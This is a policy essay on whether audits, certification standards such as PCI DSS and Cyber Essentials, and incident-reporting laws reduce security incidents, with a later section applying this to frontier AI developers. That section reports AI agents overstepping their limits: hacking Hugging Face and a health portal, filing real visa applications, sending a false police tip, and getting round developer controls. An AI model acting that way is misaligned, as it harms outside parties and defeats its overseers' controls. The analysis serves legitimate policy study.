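Regulators could measure how much inspections reduce incidents by choosing whom to inspect at random. The health department already audits some organisations at random, and could compare later breaches at those organisations with breaches at similar ones it did not audit. Random choice would remove the selection effects that spoil most studies of security. About 2 per cent of hospitals reported a breach in 2013. If audits halved that rate, the department would need to audit roughly 2,300 hospitals, and follow as many others for comparison, to have an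 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. The country has enough hospitals for such a test, but a staff of 60 investigators could not audit that many alongside their other work.

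## Whether external standards lower incident rates

The US health department had too few investigators to check a million organisations. Standards bodies avoid this problem by having companies arrange and pay for their own assessments, so standards can cover far more firms than government inspectors could. But an assessor can approve a company whose systems have many flaws.

| Standard | Who sets it | Who checks | What a firm risks by falling short |
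|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, for payment cards | A council formed by five card brands | The firm itself and a scanning company, plus an on-site assessor for the largest merchants | The bank account through which it takes card payments |
| Chip-card liability rule | The card brands | Nobody | The cost of counterfeit fraud |
| Cyber Essentials | UK government | An assessor who reviews the firm's answers and, at the higher level, tests its systems | Some government contracts |
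| Cybersecurity rules for defence suppliers | US Defense Department | At first the supplier itself, now often an outside assessor | Defence contracts |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services | US government | An outside assessor | Permission to serve federal agencies |

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its 12 requirements, on subjects such as network security and access control, break down into 79 more detailed items. Merchants report on their compliance to their banks, and the banks report on their own compliance to the card brands.

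Every merchant must fill in a questionnaire about its own security and pass a quarterly scan, in which a company checks the merchant's web servers over the internet for known flaws. On-site audits are compulsory for merchants with more than six million card transactions a year and sometimes for those with more than one million, so most online shops never have one.

In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which officially complied with the payment card industry's security standard. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) reports that many other merchants that suffered breaches also complied. This would happen even if the standard worked well, because merchants have to comply in order to take cards. If 90 per cent of merchants were certified and certification halved the chance of a breach, certified merchants would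 still suffer 82 per cent of the breaches. A fair test would compare breach rates at certified merchants and similar uncertified ones, but similar ones would be hard to find, because a merchant that takes cards without complying is probably careless in other ways too.

#### A test of the scanning companies

Rahaman and colleagues instead examined how easily an insecure website could pass. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle find 29 of them from outside, and the card industry's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before it can pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, fixed only the flaws each company required them to fix, and had the shop scanned again until it passed.

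| Scanning company | On the council's approved list | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper company uses the more expensive one's scanning system. All six companies passed the shop while it still sent login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the flaws in the shop's login pages that let an attacker send commands to its database. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the database, which should have been an automatic failure, but four passed the shop anyway.

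Some of these flaws are hard to find from outside. In the same experiment, four general-purpose website scanners found very few of the flaws that the card-industry scanners had missed. But that difficulty does not excuse a company that finds a disqualifying flaw and issues a certificate anyway. Merchants choose their own scanning company, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Illinois's AI audits, although the experiment did not examine motives. The council already tests scanning companies on a trial website before it approves them, but that did not prevent these results.

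Even a perfect scanner would have missed six of the 35 flaws, such as storing card numbers without encryption, because they can't be detected from outside. For a small shop, the only check on these flaws is a questionnaire it fills out itself.

The researchers then looked for 17 kinds of flaw on 1,203 real websites that accepted cards, using a tool designed not to disrupt them. At least one flaw that should have prevented certification appeared on 86 per cent of the sites. That figure needs some care because Rahaman and colleagues assumed, but did not confirm, that most of the sites were certified, since banks require it. In addition, the most common disqualifying flaw, a failure to check program code loaded from elsewhere, does damage only if someone tampers with that code. It appeared on 63 per cent of the sites, while 14 per cent failed to move visitors to an encrypted connection and none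 accepted the default database password.

The study counted flaws, not break-ins, so it can't show whether card thefts would be more common without PCI DSS. It does show that a certificate was weak evidence that a shop met the standard.

#### Chip cards and the cost of fraud

In October 2015 the main card brands in the United States changed who paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. If the customer's bank had issued a chip card but the shop still relied on the magnetic stripe, the shop bore the loss instead of the bank. A stripe gives the shop's terminal the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate, while a chip produces a new code each time.

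Enforcing this rule did not require a scanner or an auditor. A shop that kept its old terminal had to pay even if it passed every inspection.

Counterfeit card fraud in American shops fell as chip terminals spread, while fraud rose in online purchases, where no terminal reads the chip. The growth of online shopping would have increased online fraud anyway, but thieves who could no longer use stolen card numbers in shops also had a reason to try them online. The fall in counterfeit fraud therefore overstates the overall benefit.

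The chips also reduced the harm from breaches but not necessarily their number, since thieves could still steal card data from a retailer's computers. The liability rule reduced fraud partly because chips were harder to copy than stripes. Otherwise, the rule would have changed who paid for the fraud without reducing it.

### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It does not claim to stop advanced attackers who have chosen a particular target. The scheme covers five areas:

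- firewalls, which restrict the connections that a network accepts
- secure settings on computers and other devices
- control of user accounts
- protection against malicious software
- prompt security updates

The first two areas and the last overlap with reducing the attack surface and patching quickly, the measures that Woods and Seymour found most consistently linked to fewer incidents. Cyber Essentials is therefore a promising candidate for a standard that lowers incident rates. For the basic certificate, a board member signs the organisation's answers to a questionnaire and an assessor reviews them. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

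#### What the 98.5 per cent figure means

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also describes a simulation by Such and others that seems to show near-perfect protection. The researchers invented four companies with computer networks and drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of the 200, 137 could have affected at least one of the companies. The Cyber Essentials measures wholly or partly dealt with 135 of those 137 flaws (98.5 per cent).

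Real companies would do worse than those in the simulation, which were assumed to install patches on time, because many don't. The simulation also gave every flaw the same chance of selection, whereas attackers choose flaws that give them the most access for the least effort. About 5 per cent of known flaws are ever exploited, which would be about seven of the 137 if these were typical. If those seven included the two flaws that the measures missed, the scheme would have failed against more than a quarter of the exploited flaws. It might equally have stopped all seven. Where the measures worked only "partly", an attacker may still have got in but been able to do less afterwards.

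The simulation shows that the five areas are relevant to most flaws an outsider could exploit. This helps in choosing what to put in a standard, but it does not measure how many certified firms have had break-ins.

#### Fewer insurance claims

The government commissioned a broader assessment, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not count attacks, because many organisations go years without one and others may not admit to them.

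The evidence was mainly opinion. For example, 82 per cent of current and past certificate holders were confident that the scheme's measures protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that the scheme works.

The strongest-looking result came from outside the survey. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs the scheme with a government department, certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later put the difference at 92 per cent, using data from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification.

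Ministers have treated the later figure as proof that the scheme works. In a 2024 speech, Feryal Clark, the UK government's cybersecurity minister, said "we can now prove" that it improves security. A 2026 UK government press release again gave 92 per cent, as the figure for "last year", and said this proved the scheme worked.

A lower claim rate among certified firms doesn't prove that certification prevents incidents, because a selection effect could produce a similar difference. Suppose that certification does nothing, but careful firms make one claim a year for every 200 firms, careless firms make one for every 20, and most of the careful firms get certified. Certified firms could then still have a lower claim rate than uncertified ones.

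| | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Careless | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Claims in a year | 95 | 455 |

Certified firms could make 79 per cent fewer claims without certification preventing any, if firms that already had good security were more likely to seek it. The evaluation gives some reasons to suspect this. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the measures anyway, and Pye Tait Consulting accepts that they may have been more inclined towards good security from the start. They were also more worried about an attack, at 5.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified, although the scheme itself may have increased their concern.

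The insurance could also distort the comparison. Eligible firms with turnover below £20 million can get up to £25,000 of cover at no extra cost when they certify. Some may forget they have it or claim on a larger policy instead. Firms that buy cover themselves may do so because they expect to need it.

Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. To produce a 92 per cent gap, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, even if every careful firm was certified and no careless firm was. The largest ratio for any single measure in Marsh's insurance data was 5.58. The scheme therefore probably has some benefit, especially as it is clear how its measures would keep intruders out, but nobody can tell from these figures whether that benefit is closer to 20 or 80 per cent.

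Woods and Seymour report a smaller difference from a survey in Israel. Among firms with six easy measures in place, including prompt updates and two-factor authentication, 42 per cent said they had suffered an attack in the past year, compared with 80 per cent of firms without them. The firms assessed themselves, and those with the measures may again have differed from the others in other ways.

Clark also said that organisations had fewer incidents through their suppliers if they required those suppliers to be certified. The evaluation published the same day offers little support for this claim, though she may have had other data in mind. Only 8 per cent of certificate holders had noticed fewer such incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, while 35 per cent had not and 57 per cent could not tell.

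The government could measure the effect of certification on incident rates much better by offering it free to randomly chosen firms. The Record reported that fewer than 1 per cent of more than five million eligible organisations were certified in early 2024, so there are plenty to choose from. If 5 per cent of uncertified firms had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, a trial with about 900 firms in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, provided that the firms took up the offer.

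Government contracts allow a cheaper but rougher test. In the survey, 35 per cent of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because a government contract required it. Since caution was not their main reason, researchers could compare their claims with those of similar firms whose contracts had no such clause.

### Conditions in US government contracts

The US Defense Department requires suppliers to protect sensitive but unclassified military information on their own computers. At first it let them attest to their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of suppliers and found that they did not consistently have the required security measures. Some lacked multi-factor authentication, handled software flaws badly or left the information poorly protected, according to Mitch and colleagues.

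These suppliers had a valuable contract to lose and a detailed list of what to do, but nobody was checking whether they did it. Under the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many suppliers now have to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

The audit, like the early audits of American health organisations, is good evidence against relying on self-attestation. It doesn't show how many suppliers knowingly signed a false statement and how many misunderstood the rules, or whether outside assessments prevent theft. To test whether assessments prevent theft, the department would have to compare break-ins at suppliers assessed early with those at similar suppliers still waiting, and allow for the possibility that assessors may uncover old intrusions nobody had noticed.

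#### When approval takes too long

Assessments can also cause delays. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, has struggled to keep up with the number of companies that want approval. Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded to the delays by using services that FedRAMP had not approved.

A strict standard could lose its benefit if agencies use unapproved services while they wait for reviews. Suppose an approved service has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year and an unapproved one has a 3 per cent chance. If the queue is so long that 40 per cent of the services in use are unapproved, the average risk is 1.8 per cent. A quicker, looser review might raise the risk for approved services to 1.5 per cent but cut the unapproved share to 5 per cent. The average risk would then be about 1.6 per cent, slightly lower than under the strict standard.

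These numbers are illustrative, and an unapproved service is not necessarily insecure, since FedRAMP may approve the same product a year later. But the example shows why incident figures for approved services alone would make the programme look more effective than it is, because they would leave out the services that agencies adopted to avoid the wait. More assessors would shorten the queue without lowering the standard, if the government could find and pay them.

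### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 involve outside assessors but leave companies a lot of choice about which measures to adopt, so companies that meet them may still lack measures that other standards require. In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 53 organisations had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials requirements.

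With so few organisations, the true share could plausibly be from about 29 to 55 per cent. Some organisations may have had good reasons to leave a measure out. Still, a customer who sees an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shouldn't assume that all the basic defences are in place. One large employer told Pye Tait Consulting that ISO/IEC 27001 allows flexibility, whereas Cyber Essentials is "very black and white in some respects".

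This survey result is about security measures, not incidents. Incident rates would be hard to compare fairly because the firms that get these certificates differ from other firms. Some are more careful than average, and several organisations in the evaluation went on to ISO/IEC 27001 after Cyber Essentials had made them take security more seriously. But firms also seek certificates because their customers entrust them with valuable data, which attracts thieves. Greater care could lower the incident rate among certified firms, and holding valuable data could raise it, even if the standard had no effect.

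A certificate may also cover only part of a company, which makes its effect harder to measure. If attackers break into a company's uncertified research network while its certified customer-service system stays secure, a study that counts incidents by company will record a failure for the standard. A study that counts only incidents inside the certified part will miss any harm caused by moving staff and money there from the rest of the company. The most informative study would follow companies for several years before and after certification, record incidents in both the certified and uncertified parts, and compare their incident rates with those of companies that applied later. The same design would suit SOC 2.

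### Changing outcomes and changing paperwork

Of these standards, the chip-card rule has the clearest link to a change in outcomes. It made the company that could prevent counterfeit fraud pay for it automatically when the fraud occurred. Under PCI DSS, a merchant loses its account only if a scanner reports a flaw and a bank acts on the report. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that some banks may not examine the reports closely. A severe penalty that depends on several people doing their jobs properly can deter a company less than a modest penalty that applies automatically.

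This kind of liability works only where someone can trace the loss to the firm responsible. Card networks can do this because they record which terminal handled each payment. Where nobody can trace the loss, an assessor has to look for weaknesses in advance.

The defence audit showed that outside checks are better than self-attestation at finding missing safeguards. But the scanning companies were also outsiders, and they passed a shop whose database was openly accessible. The inspector general had no commercial reason to please the suppliers. If defence suppliers can choose and pay their new assessors, the department may need to repeat its own audits occasionally to check whether the certificates are accurate.

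The case for specific requirements is less certain. Cyber Essentials is specific and may well work, while many firms certified to the more flexible ISO/IEC 27001 lack basic measures. But Target was breached despite complying with PCI DSS, which has 79 detailed items. Woods and Seymour stress how well a firm carries out a measure, and argue that rules requiring particular measures are unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather governments helped firms run their defences well, for instance by tracking which settings attackers exploit.

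Their argument is stronger against requirements that a firm either meets or doesn't, such as having multi-factor authentication, than against requirements that measure how well the work is done. In Marsh's data, firms that patched serious flaws within seven days were less likely to make a claim, and an assessor can check a seven-day limit by comparing each patch's release date with the date the firm installed it. Cafcass, an English child-welfare body that holds a Cyber Essentials certificate, told the evaluators that it now installs patches within 14 days.

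Specific requirements can also be easier to follow. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this was true of the detailed US rules for classified information because they were unambiguous, though others thought such rules too rigid for real workplaces. When a requirement is numerical, a second assessor can repeat the measurement to check the first assessor's work.

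## Whether evidence from other industries applies to AI developers

Most of the evidence on security spending, laws and standards comes from hospitals, shops and other ordinary organisations. Frontier AI developers differ from them in who attacks them, how much damage a theft does, how many firms there are, where the harm starts and how fast the technology changes. Some of these differences make the evidence less relevant to AI developers, while others make some remedies easier to apply to them than to other organisations.

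### Criminals and state attackers

The insurance claims, card thefts and hospital breaches that researchers count mostly involve ordinary crime. The SL5 draft assumes an operation by about 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. None of the studies measured how well patching or certification works against such an attacker.

Criminals usually want money from whichever company is easiest to rob. If a firm patches quickly, some will try another firm, so insurers see fewer claims from careful customers. But a state that wants one particular AI model will keep trying. It can also recruit an employee or buy knowledge of a flaw that has no patch yet.

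A security measure can lose most of its benefit against an attacker who simply keeps trying. Suppose that better patching halves an intruder's chance of success on each attempt, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and that a criminal gives up after five attempts while a state makes up to 500. If the attempts are independent, patching cuts the criminal's overall chance of success from about 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but cuts the state's chance over 500 attempts only from about 99 per cent to 92 per cent.

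| Attacker | Chance of getting in before the improvement | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| State, if nobody notices its failed attempts | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| State, if each failed attempt has a 2% chance of exposing and ending the operation | 34% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. But they suggest that patching does little against a patient attacker unless the company also has good monitoring, so insurance figures for patching alone can't be applied to AI developers.

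Basic security upkeep still matters against some state hackers. The group that read US officials' email in 2023 used a signing key that Microsoft should already have retired. Evidence on security certificates is less informative about defending against such hackers. Cyber Essentials is designed for common attacks. US defence suppliers do attract foreign spies, but the 2019 audit of those suppliers did not count thefts.

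This difference favours engineering investment, probably with public money, because nobody has yet built some of the defences that SL5 would need. It also gives some support to standards backed by law. Mitch and colleagues judged these the most capable of defending against states, but had no record of attacks that such a scheme had stopped.

Ordinary criminals and disloyal employees also threaten AI developers, and the older evidence from other industries applies fairly well to these threats. For example, Linwei Ding, a Google employee, uploaded the company's files to his own account, which took few resources.

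### Attackers with AI tools

The attackers in the older studies also mostly worked without capable AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that models' hacking abilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The paper also reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

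Suppose that a software maker releases a patch on the day someone discovers the flaw. If attackers took as long to exploit the flaw as the 2022 average, a company that installed the patch within seven days would have months to spare. If attackers took 10 hours, they would have 158 hours to use the flaw against that company, and 326 hours against a company that took 14 days. A 14-day limit therefore protects a company less than it used to, while the advantage of patching faster may have grown.

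Individual cases varied widely around the averages, and attackers exploited some flaws within days even in 2022. Benchmark tasks also don't necessarily include an alert defender, and defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws too. The insurance data that Woods and Seymour reviewed in 2024 can't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more. Of the measures in those data, switching off unneeded services has probably kept its value best, because even a faster attacker can't use a service that isn't running.

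The change favours companies that invest in automatic patching and expose fewer systems to attackers. It weakens the case for any law or standard that sets a deadline in days and does not revise it.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

People can cancel a card or freeze their credit when a breach letter arrives. A letter about stolen model weights would do much less good, although it might give defenders time to prepare for attacks that use the model. Quick notice still helps when an AI agent breaks into a system, because the victim can change passwords and repair the flaw that the agent used.

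Irreversible losses also make the average incident rate a poor measure of success. A developer might, for example, have 100 small incidents a year, each costing $20,000, and face a 1 per cent annual chance of a weight theft that would cost the world $10 billion.

| | Small incidents a year | Yearly chance of weight theft | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 100 | 1% | $102 million |
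| After halving small incidents | 50 | 1% | $101 million |
| After cutting the chance of theft by a tenth | 100 | 0.9% | $92 million |

Halving the number of small incidents would look like a large improvement in the company's records but would reduce the expected loss by only about 1 per cent. Cutting the chance of theft by a tenth would reduce the expected loss by ten times as much, but nobody could detect that from a count of incidents.

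The result depends on the cost of the theft, which is a guess. If the theft cost less than $1 billion, halving the small incidents would save more. Small incidents can also share a cause with large ones. A company that removes unnecessary access might prevent both careless leaks and a theft, in which case fewer leaks would be an encouraging sign. They would be less encouraging if the likely thief were a state that did not need the accounts the company closed.

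For model weights, this difference is a reason to prefer remedies that aim to prevent theft, such as engineering investment and compulsory inspection, over disclosure laws and compensation afterwards. It matters less for minor incidents involving AI agents, where the victim can usually recover and the developer can pay for the damage.

### A handful of developers

Six companies signed the White House accord, including Nvidia, which is better known for its chips than its models. Researchers can't do much statistical analysis with so few firms. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a new law halves it. Researchers would need about 430 years of combined records from developers under the law, and as many from developers outside it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With three developers in each group, collecting these records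 would take more than 140 years.

Studies of agent incidents could avoid this problem, because one company may carry out thousands of test runs and could choose at random which ones use a new kind of isolation. If agents tried to get past their limits in 1 per cent of ordinary runs and the new design halved that rate, about 4,700 runs of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. The company should count runs rather than individual agents, since agents in the same run may cooperate, as hundreds did in the Hugging Face attack. Such an experiment would compare isolation designs, but not the laws or standards that might lead a company to adopt them.

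Inspection is much more practical for AI developers than for health care organisations because there are so few of them. The US health privacy regulator once had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. That many investigators would allow ten for each of six AI developers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI, civil nuclear power, aviation and some biological research as "security-critical" sectors. Nuclear regulators already inspect operators one by one.

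The European Commission's AI Office issued its first formal requests for information to individual developers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Answers are compulsory, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the AI Office asked whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

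The small number of firms favours regulation by a small expert inspectorate, since the wider reach of paid assessors hardly matters with six companies to oversee. A standard would still give the inspectors criteria to check against. But a regulator that oversees so few companies may come to depend on them for its knowledge and future staff.

### Harm that starts inside the developer

Security standards for shops and offices are mainly meant to keep intruders out, but an AI agent can cause an incident without anyone breaking in. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none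 of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

A scan for software flaws might have found nothing wrong at either organisation. The website was open to the public, as it should have been, and the model did not need to steal a password. Anthropic needed a limit on which websites the model could reach.

Some ordinary security measures work against both thieves and escaping agents. A cap on outgoing data slows both, and an agent with access to fewer systems can do less damage. Other measures need changes. According to the National Law Review, the federal practices for agent incidents advise developers to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the program that monitors it. The practices also suggest checking the facts of an incident with models from a different family, in case related models share the same fault. An assessor who only knows how to check firewalls and staff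 accounts would not think to look for either precaution.

Outsiders suffer the damage from AI developers' security failures and can do little to prevent it, which favours regulation. A liability rule like the one for chip cards might also be suitable, because a developer's logs can sometimes tie an intrusion to a particular agent. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were behind the attack.

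Existing law does not clearly assign the loss in this way. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such hacks. A new rule could make the developer pay for the loss regardless of intent, but it would also give the developer a reason to keep poor logs unless the law required good ones.

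### Models that change faster than rules

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, three weeks after GPT-5.4 Cyber, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Code of Practice for these models followed in July 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

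Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends the EU's record. The original proposal dealt with specific uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and made no provision for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Campaigners, including Uuk's organisation, pointed this out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added duties for such models before they finished the Act. They deliberately left the details to the Code. This is a fair reply to the claim that legislators were taken by surprise, but the process is still slow.

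External standards can develop faster than statutes, as the federal practices for agent incidents did, but they can also become outdated, as the government's guidance for chemical plants did. How quickly standards develop depends on whether someone is responsible for revising them, and a standards body can neglect that job as easily as a ministry can.

The evidence also takes years to gather. Angst and colleagues needed nine years of hospital records, and a comparable study of AI developers would cover many generations of models. By the time researchers found that a method of isolating agents worked, agents might have learned to defeat it.

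OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their defences within weeks, which favours using engineering investment to choose particular measures. Standards are better suited to details that last a year or two, and laws to the general duty to protect models and outsiders.

### What incident reports could supply

Many of these gaps exist because nobody has comparable records of what happens at AI developers. Mandatory incident reports could supply some of those records. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three American states have since passed their own.

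| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
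| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines a serious incident but leaves many of its terms vague. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

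The American definition does not cover the theft of model weights by itself, which is the event that most worries people who write about AI security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to tell California until someone used the copy to hurt people.

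#### Whether developers had to report the Hugging Face attack

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report but might not require one for future incidents. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack met the definition of a serious incident, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

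A second dispute is about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers say that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act might not cover an unreleased model that escaped and broke into an Australian government website, even if it behaved in the same way.

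The state laws are a worse fit. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require more actual harm than the attack caused. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company. But it is hard to tell whether they deceived anyone, and harder to show that the attack made a catastrophe more likely.

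A developer may have to investigate before it can answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws therefore make reporting depend on the findings of an investigation. They want developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control even when nobody has been harmed.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. It also reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki, which does not obviously meet the legal test either, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Voluntary reports are useful, but they distort comparisons between companies, because a developer that reports everything will look less secure than one that reads the legal definition narrowly.

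#### What a report would need to contain

According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require incident reports to contain little more than the date and a short summary. California also asks whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. The EU Code calls for more detail. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), its reports include the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final version within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

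Those details would help an engineer to prevent a repeat. To compare investment, regulation and standards, researchers would need more.

| Information in the report | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| When the incident began, when the developer noticed it and when it told the victim | Separate better prevention from slower detection |
| Number of test runs, or of people with access to weights, in the same period | Calculate an incident rate |
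| Whether the source was a criminal, an insider, a state or an agent | Avoid mixing different problems |
| Security measures on the affected system, and which ones failed | Compare measures |
| Whether the company had each measure by choice, because of a law, or because of a standard or contract | Compare the three remedies |
| Losses to the developer and, separately, to outsiders | Estimate the externality |
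| Number of agents involved and any linked incidents | Avoid counting one attack several times |

The dates matter because delays can be long. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July 2026. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a law that only shortened the time between discovery and notice would have informed the police a few days sooner at most. By contrast, Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached an Australian health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

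The number of agents matters because official forms may assume a simpler event. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticizes the EU's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems for concentrating on one system failing once. About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, which could be reported as either one incident or several hundred if the form had space for only one agent.

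Incident reports alone would still leave out the companies and months in which nothing went wrong. Regular reports from every developer would include them, and Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for other reasons, including that it takes less time. These reports should also cover near misses, which the federal practices define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. A near miss may reveal a measure that worked. The EU Code requires companies to consider near misses when they review their risks, but Hennis notes that the Act never mentions them.

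Companies have a reason not to be candid, because a full account of what engineers knew, and when, is also useful to anyone who wants to sue. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. The National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep some findings confidential. These could include the root cause, which researchers need most.

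Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. That could work for hospitals, but readers could often guess which of six AI developers had the incident. A regulator might do better to collect full reports in confidence and share them with vetted researchers, as long as victims still learn promptly what happened to their own systems.
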